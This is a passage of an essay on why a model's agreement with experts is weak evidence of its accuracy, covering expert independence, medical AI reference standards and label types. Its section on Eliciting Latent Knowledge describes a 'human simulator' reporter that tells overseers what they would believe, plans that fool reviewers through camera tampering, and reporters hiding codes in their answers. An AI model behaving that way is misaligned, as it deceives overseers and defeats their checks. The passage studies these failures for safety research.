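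In his review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds the objection persuasive and repeats its application to climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the claim that human activity is warming the planet, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent. So their agreement should carry weight with a layperson.

Barnett's test can accommodate the point. Before hearing that the neighbour agreed, you could not have been sure that they would, because they might have judged the forecaster unreliable. So their opinion was not completely dependent in his sense. But all the evidence their agreement provides comes from their vetting of the forecaster, so once you know that they vetted the forecaster and approved, it makes no difference whether they repeat a particular forecast.

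Coady's objection is a good one for human followers, but it does not apply to a model, because a model does not choose whom to learn from. The same procedure would have fitted it just as readily to the labels of careless radiologists or a prejudiced admissions panel. The developer chose the teachers, and may have chosen well, by hiring specialists with long experience or good records. That is a reason to trust the labels, but it was available before the model was trained, so the agreement score does not add to it.

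### What independence has to mean

Philosophers have found it hard to prove that experts' agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the experts are, though this seems natural if copied agreement is weak evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' conclusions do not directly influence theirs. Autonomous experts may still learn from one another's evidence and arguments if they assess these for themselves. Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by what that probability would be if their answers were unrelated.

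Dellsén then compares two groups of experts, one more autonomous than the other, and makes two assumptions to keep the comparison fair. Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim, and the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. Under these assumptions, the claim is more likely to be true when the more autonomous group agrees on it than when the less autonomous group does.

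The proof is valid, but Wright's (2024) *The Value of Independence between Experts* argues that its assumption about agreement on true claims begs the question. More dependent groups agree more often overall. If they agree no more often on true claims, all their extra agreement must be on false ones, so the assumption itself makes them less trustworthy. Assuming instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim is no less neutral, and it reverses the result.

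As in the earlier example, each expert affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and half of all claims are true. Two independent experts both affirm a claim 34% of the time. In each of the two dependent pairs in the middle of the table below, both experts affirm a claim 40% of the time, so the pairs are equally dependent by Dellsén's measure.

| Pair of experts | Both affirm a true claim | Both affirm a false claim | Probability that a claim both affirm is true |
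|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Dependent, extra agreement all on false claims | 64% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Dependent, extra agreement all on true claims | 76% | 4% | 0.95 |
| One copies the other | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |

Two experts may agree more often than independent experts would. If the extra agreement is on false claims, the second expert adds no more evidence than a copy of the first would, but if it is on true claims, their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than agreement between independent experts.

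Dellsén replied to Wright that his own comparison applies only once both groups have agreed, so it doesn't matter that dependence might help a group agree on the truth sooner. This does not seem to save the general claim, because the last column of the table also takes the agreement as given, and the order of the pairs still depends on where the extra agreement falls. Dellsén also showed that his result holds if the dependent group is somewhat more likely to agree on the truth, as long as the difference in dependence is large enough, but that is again a condition about where the agreement falls.

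Wright thinks independence is valuable because it brings more points of view to a claim, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. Experts can be independent by thinking for themselves, or by bringing different skills and knowledge to the problem. Wright admits that the link between more points of view and noticing mistakes is a substantive claim about how groups reason, and that no theorem guarantees it.

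Correlation between two sources does not in itself weaken their agreement as evidence. Two excellent doctors will agree often because both are usually right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to be wrong about the same patients, and the overall rate of agreement does not reveal whether they do. Training pushes a model towards its teachers' answers on every case, so the model agrees more often with their mistakes as well as their correct answers, as in the last row of the table.

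### A truthful model and one that predicts what people believe

The same difficulty is central to a well-known problem in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a plan. People watch the forecast video and approve plans that seem to leave the diamond safe. But some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

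To forecast that misleading video, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to collect cases simple enough that people are confident of the answers, train the reporter on those answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

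*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answer whenever people are right, so both fit the training cases perfectly and would pass a held-out test of similar cases. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

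The imitator trained on scans, discussed at the start of this section, may never have learned the signs its teachers miss. Christiano and colleagues suppose instead that the system does contain the correct information. Even then, a test based on human labels cannot establish whether the reporter is passing it on.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim that training would produce the human simulator. The report considers it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate, because the predictor already has the understanding it needs. Its method is to look for the worst case. One person proposes a way to train the reporter, and another looks for any conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A proposal is kept only if nobody can think of such a situation. The report therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish the two reporters, but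 leaves open how often real systems would be human simulators.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Since human labels cannot separate the two reporters, the main approaches relied on some other difference between them, and the Center described a way each could fail.

The video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen. The human simulator would give the same answer in both situations, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary even when the video does not. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that a person would consider possible.

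Another proposal rewards the reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, but the reporter could also help by hiding a code in the wording of its answers, or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Proposals that blocked these simple codes won prizes, though the Center could still imagine subtler codes.

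A third approach relies on small changes. A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. The truth about the diamond is the same at the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps if they could tell when the world had changed only a little. The predictor's internal state may not show this, because a tiny change in it, like adding "not" to a stored sentence, could represent a large change in the world.

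Several of these counterexamples need pessimistic assumptions, as the Center acknowledges, so a method that fails in the worst case might still work on many real systems. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. A bad reporter will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so disagreement from even one reporter is worth taking seriously. Disagreement from a source that copies an expert nine times in ten is informative for the same reason. The advice stops working if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for being different, because disagreement then no longer depends on what happened in the vault.

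### Borrowing the experts' reliability

A model that agrees with reliable experts can stand in for them, which is a sound argument for validating models by agreement. If radiologists read 95% of scans correctly and a model matches them on 97%, the model must read at least 92% correctly. That may be all a hospital needs if it can't recruit enough radiologists.

The 95% figure, however, must come from evidence other than the agreement test. The model gets its reliability from its teachers, and the test measures only how closely it matches them. A model that perfectly imitated one of Goldberg's psychologists would have been just as poor at diagnosis as the psychologist.

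Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be a layperson's best evidence of their reliability, and he explains how a layperson can check them. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert whose predictions keep coming true must know something, at least about cases of that kind. Many of the judgements that people use to train models are never checked this way. St George's, for example, could see how the students it admitted did, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

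### Fresh experts and Watson for Oncology

Another reply is to test the model against experts who did not train it. Hospitals in several countries did this with Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. For each new patient, the program labeled possible treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended.

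Other hospitals compared these lists with the decisions of their tumour boards, meetings where specialists decide a patient's treatment. A team in Bengaluru led by the surgeon S. P. Somashekhar reported 90% agreement on 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement was 49% for gastric cancer in South Korea.

Agreement with experts who did not train the program does not measure its accuracy. The program agreed with doctors on about nine patients in ten in India and half in Korea, but this gap does not show that it was less accurate in Korea or that the Korean doctors were often wrong. Korean treatment guidelines for gastric cancer differed from American ones. For example, Korean doctors commonly prescribed S-1, a chemotherapy drug that was not approved in the United States. A program trained in New York would tend to disagree with a Korean board on such cases however good either was, and both choices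 might have been reasonable given the patients and the drugs available.

The same caution applies to the high figure from Bengaluru. By Goldman's reasoning, it supports the program's recommendations only to the extent that the board was more likely to choose a treatment the program favoured when that treatment was best. Oncologists in India and New York read much of the same research and use similar breast cancer guidelines. Where both followed a shared guideline, the board would have chosen the guideline's treatment whether or not it was best, so the match adds little evidence that it was. Both comparisons seem mainly to have measured how closely local practice resembled practice at one American hospital. Neither tested whether patients lived longer on the program's choices than on the board's.

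The Indian result was still useful because the Bengaluru doctors had not taught the program. Their agreement is some evidence that it was not just reproducing the quirks of a few people in New York, and that it could handle another hospital's patients without frequent gross mistakes. But the standard for agreement was fairly low. The team counted a case as agreement if the program listed the board's treatment as either recommended or for consideration, even if the program preferred a different one.

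The team's fuller account, published in 2018, reported 93% agreement and described a second review. The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, while the program gave its answers in 2016, when newer treatments were available. To allow for this, the board reconsidered the cases on which the two had disagreed, without seeing the program's answers. This was a fair way to deal with outdated decisions, but it could raise the agreement rate and not lower it, because the board did not reconsider the cases on which they had agreed. Some of those decisions might also have moved away from the program's advice.

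## What an agreement score implies about accuracy

The Bengaluru team called its result agreement, but researchers who test AI on medical images often compute the same kind of figure against a doctor's reading and call it sensitivity. Readers then take it for the share of disease that the model finds. The true share can be lower or higher, depending on how often the model and the doctor are wrong on the same cases, and the published counts don't include that information.

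### An imitator that reports 90% and finds 26%

Let D be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not. Let H be 1 if a human reader marked the case as diseased, and let M be 1 if the model did. A study that scores the model against the reader's labels reports

P(M=1 | H=1)

which is the probability that the model marks a case the reader marked. A doctor who sees "sensitivity: 90%" will usually take it to mean

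P(M=1 | D=1)

which is the probability that the model marks a case in which the disease is present. The two are sure to be equal only if the reader marks every diseased case and no others.

To get from one to the other, divide the diseased cases into those the reader marked and those the reader missed:

P(M=1 | D=1) = P(M=1 | H=1, D=1) × P(H=1 | D=1) + P(M=1 | H=0, D=1) × P(H=0 | D=1)

This holds for any model. P(H=1 | D=1) is the reader's sensitivity, Se_H, and P(H=0 | D=1) is 1 − Se_H. Researchers who have only the reader's labels can't measure the other two probabilities, because they don't know which cases are diseased.

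Alkhattab and Bokhary fill in the gap for one kind of model, whose answers depend on the disease only through the human label. Once you know what the reader would write, the patient's actual condition makes no further difference to what this model answers. It marks the reader's positive cases at the reported sensitivity, Se_AI, whether or not the disease is there. It marks the reader's negative cases at the reported false-positive rate, 1 − Sp_AI, where Sp_AI is the reported specificity. Putting these into the equation gives

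true sensitivity = Se_AI × Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI) × (1 − Se_H)

Their example is apical periodontitis, a dental disease. Readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions in cadaver jaws, so their sensitivity, Se_H, is 0.27. Suppose a model has a reported sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, both ordinary for this literature. Out of 1,000 diseased teeth, the reader marks 270, and the model marks 90% of those, or 243. The reader misses 730, and the model marks 2% of those, or about 15. The model therefore finds about 258 of the 1,000 lesions, so its true sensitivity is about 0.26.

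The result depends heavily on how many lesions the readers find. In a series of living patients checked with three-dimensional scans, readers of X-rays found 55% of the lesions. At that rate, the same model's true sensitivity would be 0.50.

Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the formula as a scenario, not a correction, because no one knows whether any published model behaves this way. A model that found none of the lesions its teachers missed would do slightly worse, at 0.24. A model that found many of them would do much better, and the study's figures might not show it. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, cite an estimate that 5% of teeth worldwide have the condition. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 teeth contains 1,000 diseased ones. Suppose the reader marks 270 of these and no healthy teeth, and the model marks 243 of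 the 270. The model also marks 2% of the other 19,730 teeth, about 395, which the study counts as false positives. If all 395 are healthy, the model has found 24% of the diseased teeth. If all 395 are diseased teeth that the reader missed, it has found 64%. The study would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% either way.

### A perfect model that scores 64%

Now suppose a model that makes no mistakes is scored against a fairly good expert. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the expert marks 80 of the 100 with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it. The model marks exactly the 100 who have it.

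| | Expert marks it present | Expert marks it absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect model marks it present** | 80 | 20 |
| **Perfect model marks it absent** | 45 | 855 |

The perfect model marked 80 of the 125 patients the expert marked, so the study would report its sensitivity as 64%. A model that copied the expert exactly would score 100% on every measure, even though it would miss a fifth of the patients with the disease and raise 45 false alarms. A hospital choosing between the two on their published scores would buy the less accurate model.

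The 64% is the share of the expert's positive calls that were right, so it measures the expert rather than the model, and it changes with how common the disease is. If half of the patients had the disease, the perfect model would score 94%. If only 1% had it, as might happen in screening, most of the expert's positive calls would be false alarms, and the perfect model would score 14%.

Someone who sees only the four counts in the table can't tell that the model is perfect. The counts would be the same if the expert had made no mistakes. In that case, 125 patients would have the disease, and the model would have missed 45 of them and raised 20 false alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, makes the same point about poor agreement in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Either the new test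 or the one used for comparison may be at fault, and there is "no statistical solution" for working out which.

### How shared errors move the score

The two examples differ in whether the model repeats expert mistakes. Agreement overstates how much disease the imitator finds because the imitator repeats those mistakes, and it understates how much the perfect model finds because that model repeats none of them. Real models usually fall somewhere in between.

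A model can look less accurate than it is even when it shares errors with its reference standard. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed this, although some statisticians had said that shared errors always make a model look better. Shared errors raise agreement, but they may raise it by less than the model loses for being right when the reference standard is wrong. In the paper's example, the test and the reference standard each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors overlap moderately. The test's sensitivity then looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the opposite happens to its specificity.

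The table gives numbers for a case like this, with a true sensitivity of 80% throughout. The partly shared errors are set halfway between unrelated and identical. The test and the reference then mark the same 72% of the diseased patients, compared with 64% if their errors are unrelated and 80% if they are identical. They wrongly mark the same 12% of the healthy patients, compared with 4% and 20%.

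| Share of patients with the disease | Apparent sensitivity, unrelated errors | Apparent sensitivity, partly shared errors | Apparent sensitivity, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 76% | 88% | 100% |

When few patients have the disease, most of those the reference standard calls positive are healthy, and the test's agreement score falls each time it correctly calls one of them negative. When most patients have the disease, nearly all of the reference's positive calls are correct, and the test tends to find the same cases because the two miss many of the same patients.

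Researchers can't tell from agreement data which column applies, because that depends on how often the model and the expert are wrong together. A table of agreement has four counts with a known total, so it supplies only three independent numbers. But there are seven unknowns: how common the disease is, the sensitivity and specificity of the model, the sensitivity and specificity of the expert, and how much their errors overlap among diseased and among healthy patients. Many different combinations of these values produce the same table. Collecting more cases only measures the same three numbers more precisely.

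Statisticians can sometimes calculate true accuracy from apparent accuracy if they know the reference standard's own error rates, and *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for doing so. These methods are useful when the test's errors are unrelated to the reference's. When *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several of them on simulated data with related errors, they all performed poorly. It is also hard to assume that errors are unrelated when, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* points out, the model and the reference both rest on the same underlying phenomenon, and two readings of one X-ray are a very clear example of this.

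### Forty-four studies of one dental disease

Alkhattab and Bokhary checked the methods sections of 44 studies of AI for apical periodontitis to see how often this problem arises. Thirty-four used a reading of the same image or a label of unknown origin, and two more combined a reading of the image with other information.

That leaves eight studies with an independent reference, and only six of those tested whether a model could detect existing disease. Five of the six checked a flat X-ray against cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan, and one used tissue as the reference. The other two studies labelled X-rays by the outcome of treatment years later, so they tested prediction rather than detection. Eleven of the 44 studies used models that read cone-beam scans, which are better images than flat X-rays, but none of the eleven had a reference independent of the scan.

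It is also hard to judge how good the human labels were. Only 17 of the 44 studies reported an agreement statistic for their labellers, and in at least one the kappa was as low as 0.27.

The review has several limitations, most of which Alkhattab and Bokhary state themselves. They did not register a protocol, and they capped the number of records each search retrieved, so the 44 studies may not represent the field. They screened and coded the studies in a single pass with an AI assistant, but then checked every reference standard classification against the study's wording. Five of the studies share a labelling platform, some authors or both, so they aren't fully independent. The evidence on what X-rays miss compared with tissue comes from two human cadaver series and one series in dogs. These limitations are reasons not to quote 77% as the rate for dental AI in general, but they don't cast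 much doubt on the main finding, because Alkhattab and Bokhary would have had to misclassify a dozen studies for the share to drop to half.

The dental platform mentioned earlier, with two very different scores, is Diagnocat. Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, ran it on 20 X-rays showing 60 teeth. One radiology specialist and one trainee provided the labels by reading the same X-rays. The platform missed one tooth that the readers had called unhealthy, and its sensitivity was 92.3%. This means the readers had called only 13 teeth unhealthy, and a second miss would have lowered the sensitivity to 85%.

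Allihaibi and colleagues tested the same family of products on 339 teeth, using cone-beam scans that two root-canal specialists had read blind. The platform found 47.9% of the diseased teeth, and clinicians found 65.3%. If the clinicians' own labels had been the reference, the clinicians would have scored 100% by definition.

The two studies differ in size, design, patients and conditions as well as in their reference standards, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reference standards. Lesion size could matter a great deal. In *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* (Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt, 2026), Diagnocat found 24% of the lesions in the smallest size grade on cone-beam scans and 83% of those two grades larger. Two samples with different mixes of lesion sizes could therefore give very different results with the same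 reference standard. But some of the difference in mix comes from the reference standard itself, because readers of a flat X-ray can only label a tooth as diseased if the lesion shows, and large lesions show more often.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between the two results the reference might explain. Suppose the two readers in the small study were as good as the clinicians in the large one and would have found 65.3% of the lesions visible on a cone-beam scan. If the platform purely imitated such readers, its reported 92.3% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 61%. The reference would then account for about 31 of the 44 points between the results, and other differences would account for the rest. The higher figure is based on only 13 diseased teeth, so the calculation indicates the general size of the effect at most.

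### Three faults that need different remedies

Alkhattab and Bokhary separate three faults that people tend to group together as "imperfect labels", and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A reference standard may be imperfect. In the cadaver series, cone-beam CT found only 89% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. If the reference's errors are independent of the model's, they make the model look less accurate than it is. This is the easiest fault to manage, because researchers can measure the reference's error rates in a separate study and correct for them.

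The reference standard may also share its errors with the model. In most of the 44 dental studies, the reader and the model used the same image, so they were likely to miss the same lesions. A shared habit of judgement also makes shared errors likely. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will go to intensive care, trained and tested on records of who was admitted. If the hospital's admissions were biased, the bias passes into both the reference standard and the model. Hiding the model's answers from the labellers doesn't help, because the errors didn't come from the model. Researchers need information that neither the model nor the labellers used.

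Finally, the model's output may become part of the reference standard, as it did when annotators saw a language model's suggestions before choosing their tags. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias. It can happen less visibly when a hospital orders a second, more thorough test only for patients the new system has flagged, and the FDA advises against any comparison that uses the new test's result in this way. Hiding the model's output does solve this problem. But Alkhattab and Bokhary found that none of the 44 studies described letting the model's output influence the labels, so hiding it would have changed little in those studies.

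One project can have all three faults. A radiologist who saves time by correcting a model's marks on a set of X-rays will make some slips, accept some of the model's mistakes, and miss the lesions that aren't visible on the X-rays.

### What reporting rules ask for

Medical journals use checklists to make authors describe their studies fully. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the main checklist for studies of AI and diagnosis. More than 240 clinicians, researchers and other participants helped develop it, and it adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests.

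Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concern the labels. Authors should say who annotated the data and how experienced they were, describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it. They should also say whether the people who set the reference standard could see the model's results or the patient's clinical information. An honest answer to this last item would reveal incorporation bias. The item comes close to covering whether the labellers had information that the model lacked, but it doesn't require authors to report this directly, and they satisfy it equally well by answering no.

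CLAIM 2024, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, calls for much the same. It also replaces the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because a label may itself be uncertain. Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed these two checklists and three others and found that none has an item on whether the label came from something other than the data the model used. A study can therefore comply with every item and still test a model against a reading of the model's own input. They suggest adding one sentence to an existing CLAIM item, which seems a small change. They also warn that estimates of whether dental AI is worth its cost already use the higher figures as if they measured how much disease the software finds.

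The FDA's nonbinding advice is older and in one respect stricter. It follows standard medical usage in defining a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. When a study compares a new test with anything less, the FDA recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", although the arithmetic is the same. Under this advice, Diagnocat's 92.3% would be its positive percent agreement with two readers of the same X-rays.

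The guidance shows why the name matters with a hypothetical study of 220 patients. A new test agrees with an older one on 211 patients, but both tests are wrong on seven of those. The positive percent agreement is 90.9%, which overstates the new test's true sensitivity of 86.3%. The negative percent agreement is 97.2%, which understates its true specificity of 99.4%. If the study had included four times as many patients without the condition, the positive percent agreement would have fallen to 76.8%, although neither test had changed.

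The FDA also discourages reporting a single overall agreement rate. In another of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients. One is positive for 98% of the patients who tested positive on the older test, and the other for 68%.

The FDA's advice has a weak point because it defines a reference standard as the best available method, based on opinion and practice in the medical and regulatory community. If a profession regards an expert's reading of the image as the best available method, a company can argue that the reading is a reference standard and continue to report its result as sensitivity.

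When a good method is too expensive to use on every patient, the FDA guidance recommends using it on a random sample of patients, or on all the patients on whom the two tests disagree plus a random sample of those on whom they agree. Researchers then adjust the estimates for how they chose the sample. Both designs include some patients on whom the tests agree, so researchers can find errors that both tests make. Latent class models try to estimate accuracy without a trustworthy reference, but the FDA notes that different versions can fit the data equally well and give very different answers.

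Rechecking only the disagreements, as the Bengaluru tumour board did, can make a new test look more accurate than it is. In the study of 220 patients, the tests disagreed on nine, and a recheck would show that the new test was right about eight of them. If the researchers corrected the older test's results for those eight, agreement would rise from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's true accuracy is 96.4%, but the seven mistakes that both tests made would still count as correct because nobody would have rechecked them. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise agreement.

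### Physics problems with errors in the answer key

Expert answers can also be wrong in fields where experts have time to work carefully. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a leading expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to five AI agents and automatically scored each agent's final answer against the specialist's. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, solved 49 of the 50.

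Chandra and colleagues initially gave the model a lower score because they judged that it had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The specialists corrected their work, and the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. With 50 problems, each error in the key would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points despite a correct answer, just as a fallible expert's errors lowered the score of the perfect model above.

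The physicists were better able than radiologists to settle such disputes because they could recheck a calculation and find the wrong step. A radiologist who rechecks an X-ray can't find a lesion that the image doesn't show.

Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers they had marked wrong, so the FDA's objection applies in principle. A problem would still count as solved if the model and the specialist had made the same mistake. After the final runs, they also changed the answer key for two problems whose wording left a convention open, to accept the agents' choices. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the key could contain a model's mistake.

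Matching wrong answers are much less of a worry for the physics problems than for a diagnostic test. When the only answers are yes and no, two wrong answers always match. The physics problems asked for numbers or sequences that are hard to guess, so two unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same result. A false match would need a common source of error, such as a formula from the literature that both the model and the specialist had misapplied. Two of the weaker agents, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, did misapply the same published formulas on one problem, using equations for five dimensions where the problem called for four. The specialist who solved that problem had co-written the paper containing those formulas and had spent about a day adapting them, and both agents' answers were marked wrong.

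## When human judgement defines the right answer and when it can be mistaken

The physicists could correct their answer key because each calculation had a right answer regardless of what anyone thought. Some questions have no such answer. If you ask someone which of two songs they like better, you can check the reply only against their own preference. Agreement with experts is circular as evidence only if their judgement could have been wrong, so we need to know what their answers are about before we can decide how much weight to give the agreement.

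### A shadow, an infection and a treatment

A doctor looking at a chest X-ray might say "this radiograph shows a shadow", "this patient has an infection" and "this patient should be treated". A dataset could record all three statements as expert labels, but each needs to be judged by a different standard.

A shadow, in this sense, is a patch that looks abnormal to a trained reader. If nearly all careful readers with a good screen see no shadow, no further fact could prove them wrong, so agreement with them measures correctness. One reader can still make a mistake, so several readers are a better standard than one.

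An infection is different because the microbes are either in the lung or not, regardless of how the image looks. All the readers could be wrong, so their agreement is only fallible evidence.

Whether to treat depends on the chance of infection and on how much the possible results matter. Suppose treating an infected patient does good *B*, treating an uninfected one does harm *H*, and the chance of infection is *p*. Treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is above *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). That threshold is 25% if the good is three times the harm, and 50% if they are equal. Two doctors who both put the chance at 40% can therefore disagree about treatment because they weigh the good and harm differently. A model's agreement with either doctor depends both on how well it judges the medical facts and on how similar its values are to the doctor's,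 and the score doesn't separate the two.

| What the label is about | Example | What agreement amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| How something looks to trained readers | A shadow on an X-ray | A measure of correctness, given enough careful readers |
| A present fact | An infection | Fallible evidence |
| A later event | A return to hospital within a month | Fallible evidence, until the month is over |
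| Whether a case breaks a rule | A school meal with too much sugar | Depends on whether the rule leaves the decision to the judges |
| A person's taste | Which of two songs a listener likes | A measure of correctness if the listener is the judge, and neither if it is someone else |
| What to do | Treating the patient | Fallible evidence about the facts, and neither for how to weigh them |

Combining several people's judgements doesn't change whether those judgements define the right answer or can be mistaken. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, contrasts two averages. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The ox's weight didn't depend on the guesses, so the crowd could have been wrong. LIBOR, an interest rate, was itself an average of estimates that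 banks submitted, so a model that predicted the average correctly was right about LIBOR even if every bank's estimate was unrealistic.

It is less clear whether human judgement defines the right answer for emotion labels. Kucharski looked at GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The final dataset kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, so the official answer was "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A model trained on these consensus labels predicted them better than 87% of the human annotators did. The model succeeds if its target is the result of the dataset's voting rule, but if the target is what the writer felt, it has learned to predict strangers' guesses.

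### Judging a fact and judging a violation

To automate a school's ban on sugary meals, a developer could have people label which meals are high in sugar, train a model on the labels and treat every sugary meal as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly if a meal breaks the rule.

The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty people looked at each item without seeing the rule and said whether each feature was present. If a person ticked any of the three, the researchers counted the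 answer as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

Each rule depended only on its three features, so asking people about the features should have given the same results as asking whether the rule was violated. But people were less likely to report a violation than to report features that implied one. With the factual questions, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was higher by an average of less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two sets of labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

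The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told the factual labellers more about the purpose, for example that the meals should be healthy and wholesome. They suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone. By the same arithmetic as for treatment, someone who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should report a violation only when at least 75% sure, but might call a meal sugary when 51% sure.

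Models trained on the factual labels were worse at predicting people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken than models trained on those judgements, and they predicted too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50 to 95% of the data was discarded. The problem would not have shown up in a held-out test labelled with the same factual questions.

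Those accuracy figures rest on the assumption that the direct judgements are correct, which is debatable. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether a judge should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then give reasons, as many courts do. The lenient judges were mistaken if the school wanted every sugary meal off the menu, but the factual labels were wrong if it wanted people to use discretion. More labels of either kind would not settle which were right, because that depends on what the school meant the rule to do. The labellers were ordinary online workers, so the gap might be smaller or larger among people who apply such rules for a living.

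The medical equivalent would be to use prescriptions as labels for infection. A doctor who treats once the chance of infection reaches 25% will prescribe to many patients who probably don't have one, and a model trained on those prescriptions would predict too many infections.

### Whether a choice can be a mistake

How to weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects is largely up to the patient. Patients know how much they mind nausea or a week in bed, and they live with the result. Anyone who overrules a patient needs another standard, and that person's own preferences are not obviously a better one.

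The case for accepting a patient's choice is strongest when the patient understood the options and picked the one that best serves their aims. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ask what evidence could prove that such a person should have had different aims. They argue that claims of this sort often turn out to be about consequences the person overlooked. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that if someone picks one of two options, no data can show whether they would have been happier picking the other from the same pair. Kőszegi and Rabin think that people make mistakes, but still regard inferring well-being from choices, with sensible extra assumptions, as the best scientific approach so far.

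But people often don't understand their options. A patient may ask for antibiotics because they wrongly believe antibiotics cure colds, or may not realize they could wait two days instead. People can also lack self-control. They typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up they sometimes take the $100 rather than wait another day.

Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin users put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, with real money and real drugs. Users who were not craving at the time offered significantly less than users who were, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. At least some of these prices must have reflected how users felt at that moment rather than what the dose would be worth to them later.

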